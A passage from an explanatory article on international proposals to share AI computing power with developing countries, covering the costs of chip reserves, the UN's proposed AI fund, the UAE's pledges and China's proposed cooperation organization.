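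The offer would be harder to sustain than to make. If the chips last five years, replacing them would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.4 billion a year, and a supplier could quietly stop paying. A shared reserve would be cheaper, since few states would need it at once. A pool of 20,000 chips, enough to give ten states 2,000 each, would cost between $1.2 billion and $2 billion to build. By comparison, the nuclear bank's donors paid $150 million, which the IAEA expects to last at least 20 years.

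### Money and declarations

Nobody has offered anything on the scale of the 70-state example. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, came closest in February 2026, when he called for a global AI fund with a fundraising target of $3 billion to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. If the UN raised all of it and spent it only on chips and the buildings to house them, it could equip 15 to 25 states at the prices above.

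In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates pledged $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, including computing power, and Woodward and Rogoyski mention a supercomputer in India that it financed. The Emirates itself needs American licences for its advanced chips, so both efforts depend on whether the United States keeps granting those licences.

Guterres made his appeal at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. An accompanying charter on wider access to AI's basic resources is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to supply chips. India rents out tens of thousands of subsidised chips for less than a dollar an hour each, but only to users in India.

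The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, has no compute to distribute. Dennis and colleagues had suggested that poorer states could use it to help design benefit sharing. Just before the meeting, Chatham House doubted that global rules could work without the United States, whose government prefers to deal with one country at a time.

China's offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with a headquarters in Shanghai. He said China would share its experience and products, especially with the Global South, but he named no sum of money or number of chips. Because chips are scarce in China, the most useful thing it can share is its open models, which other countries can download without joining the organization.
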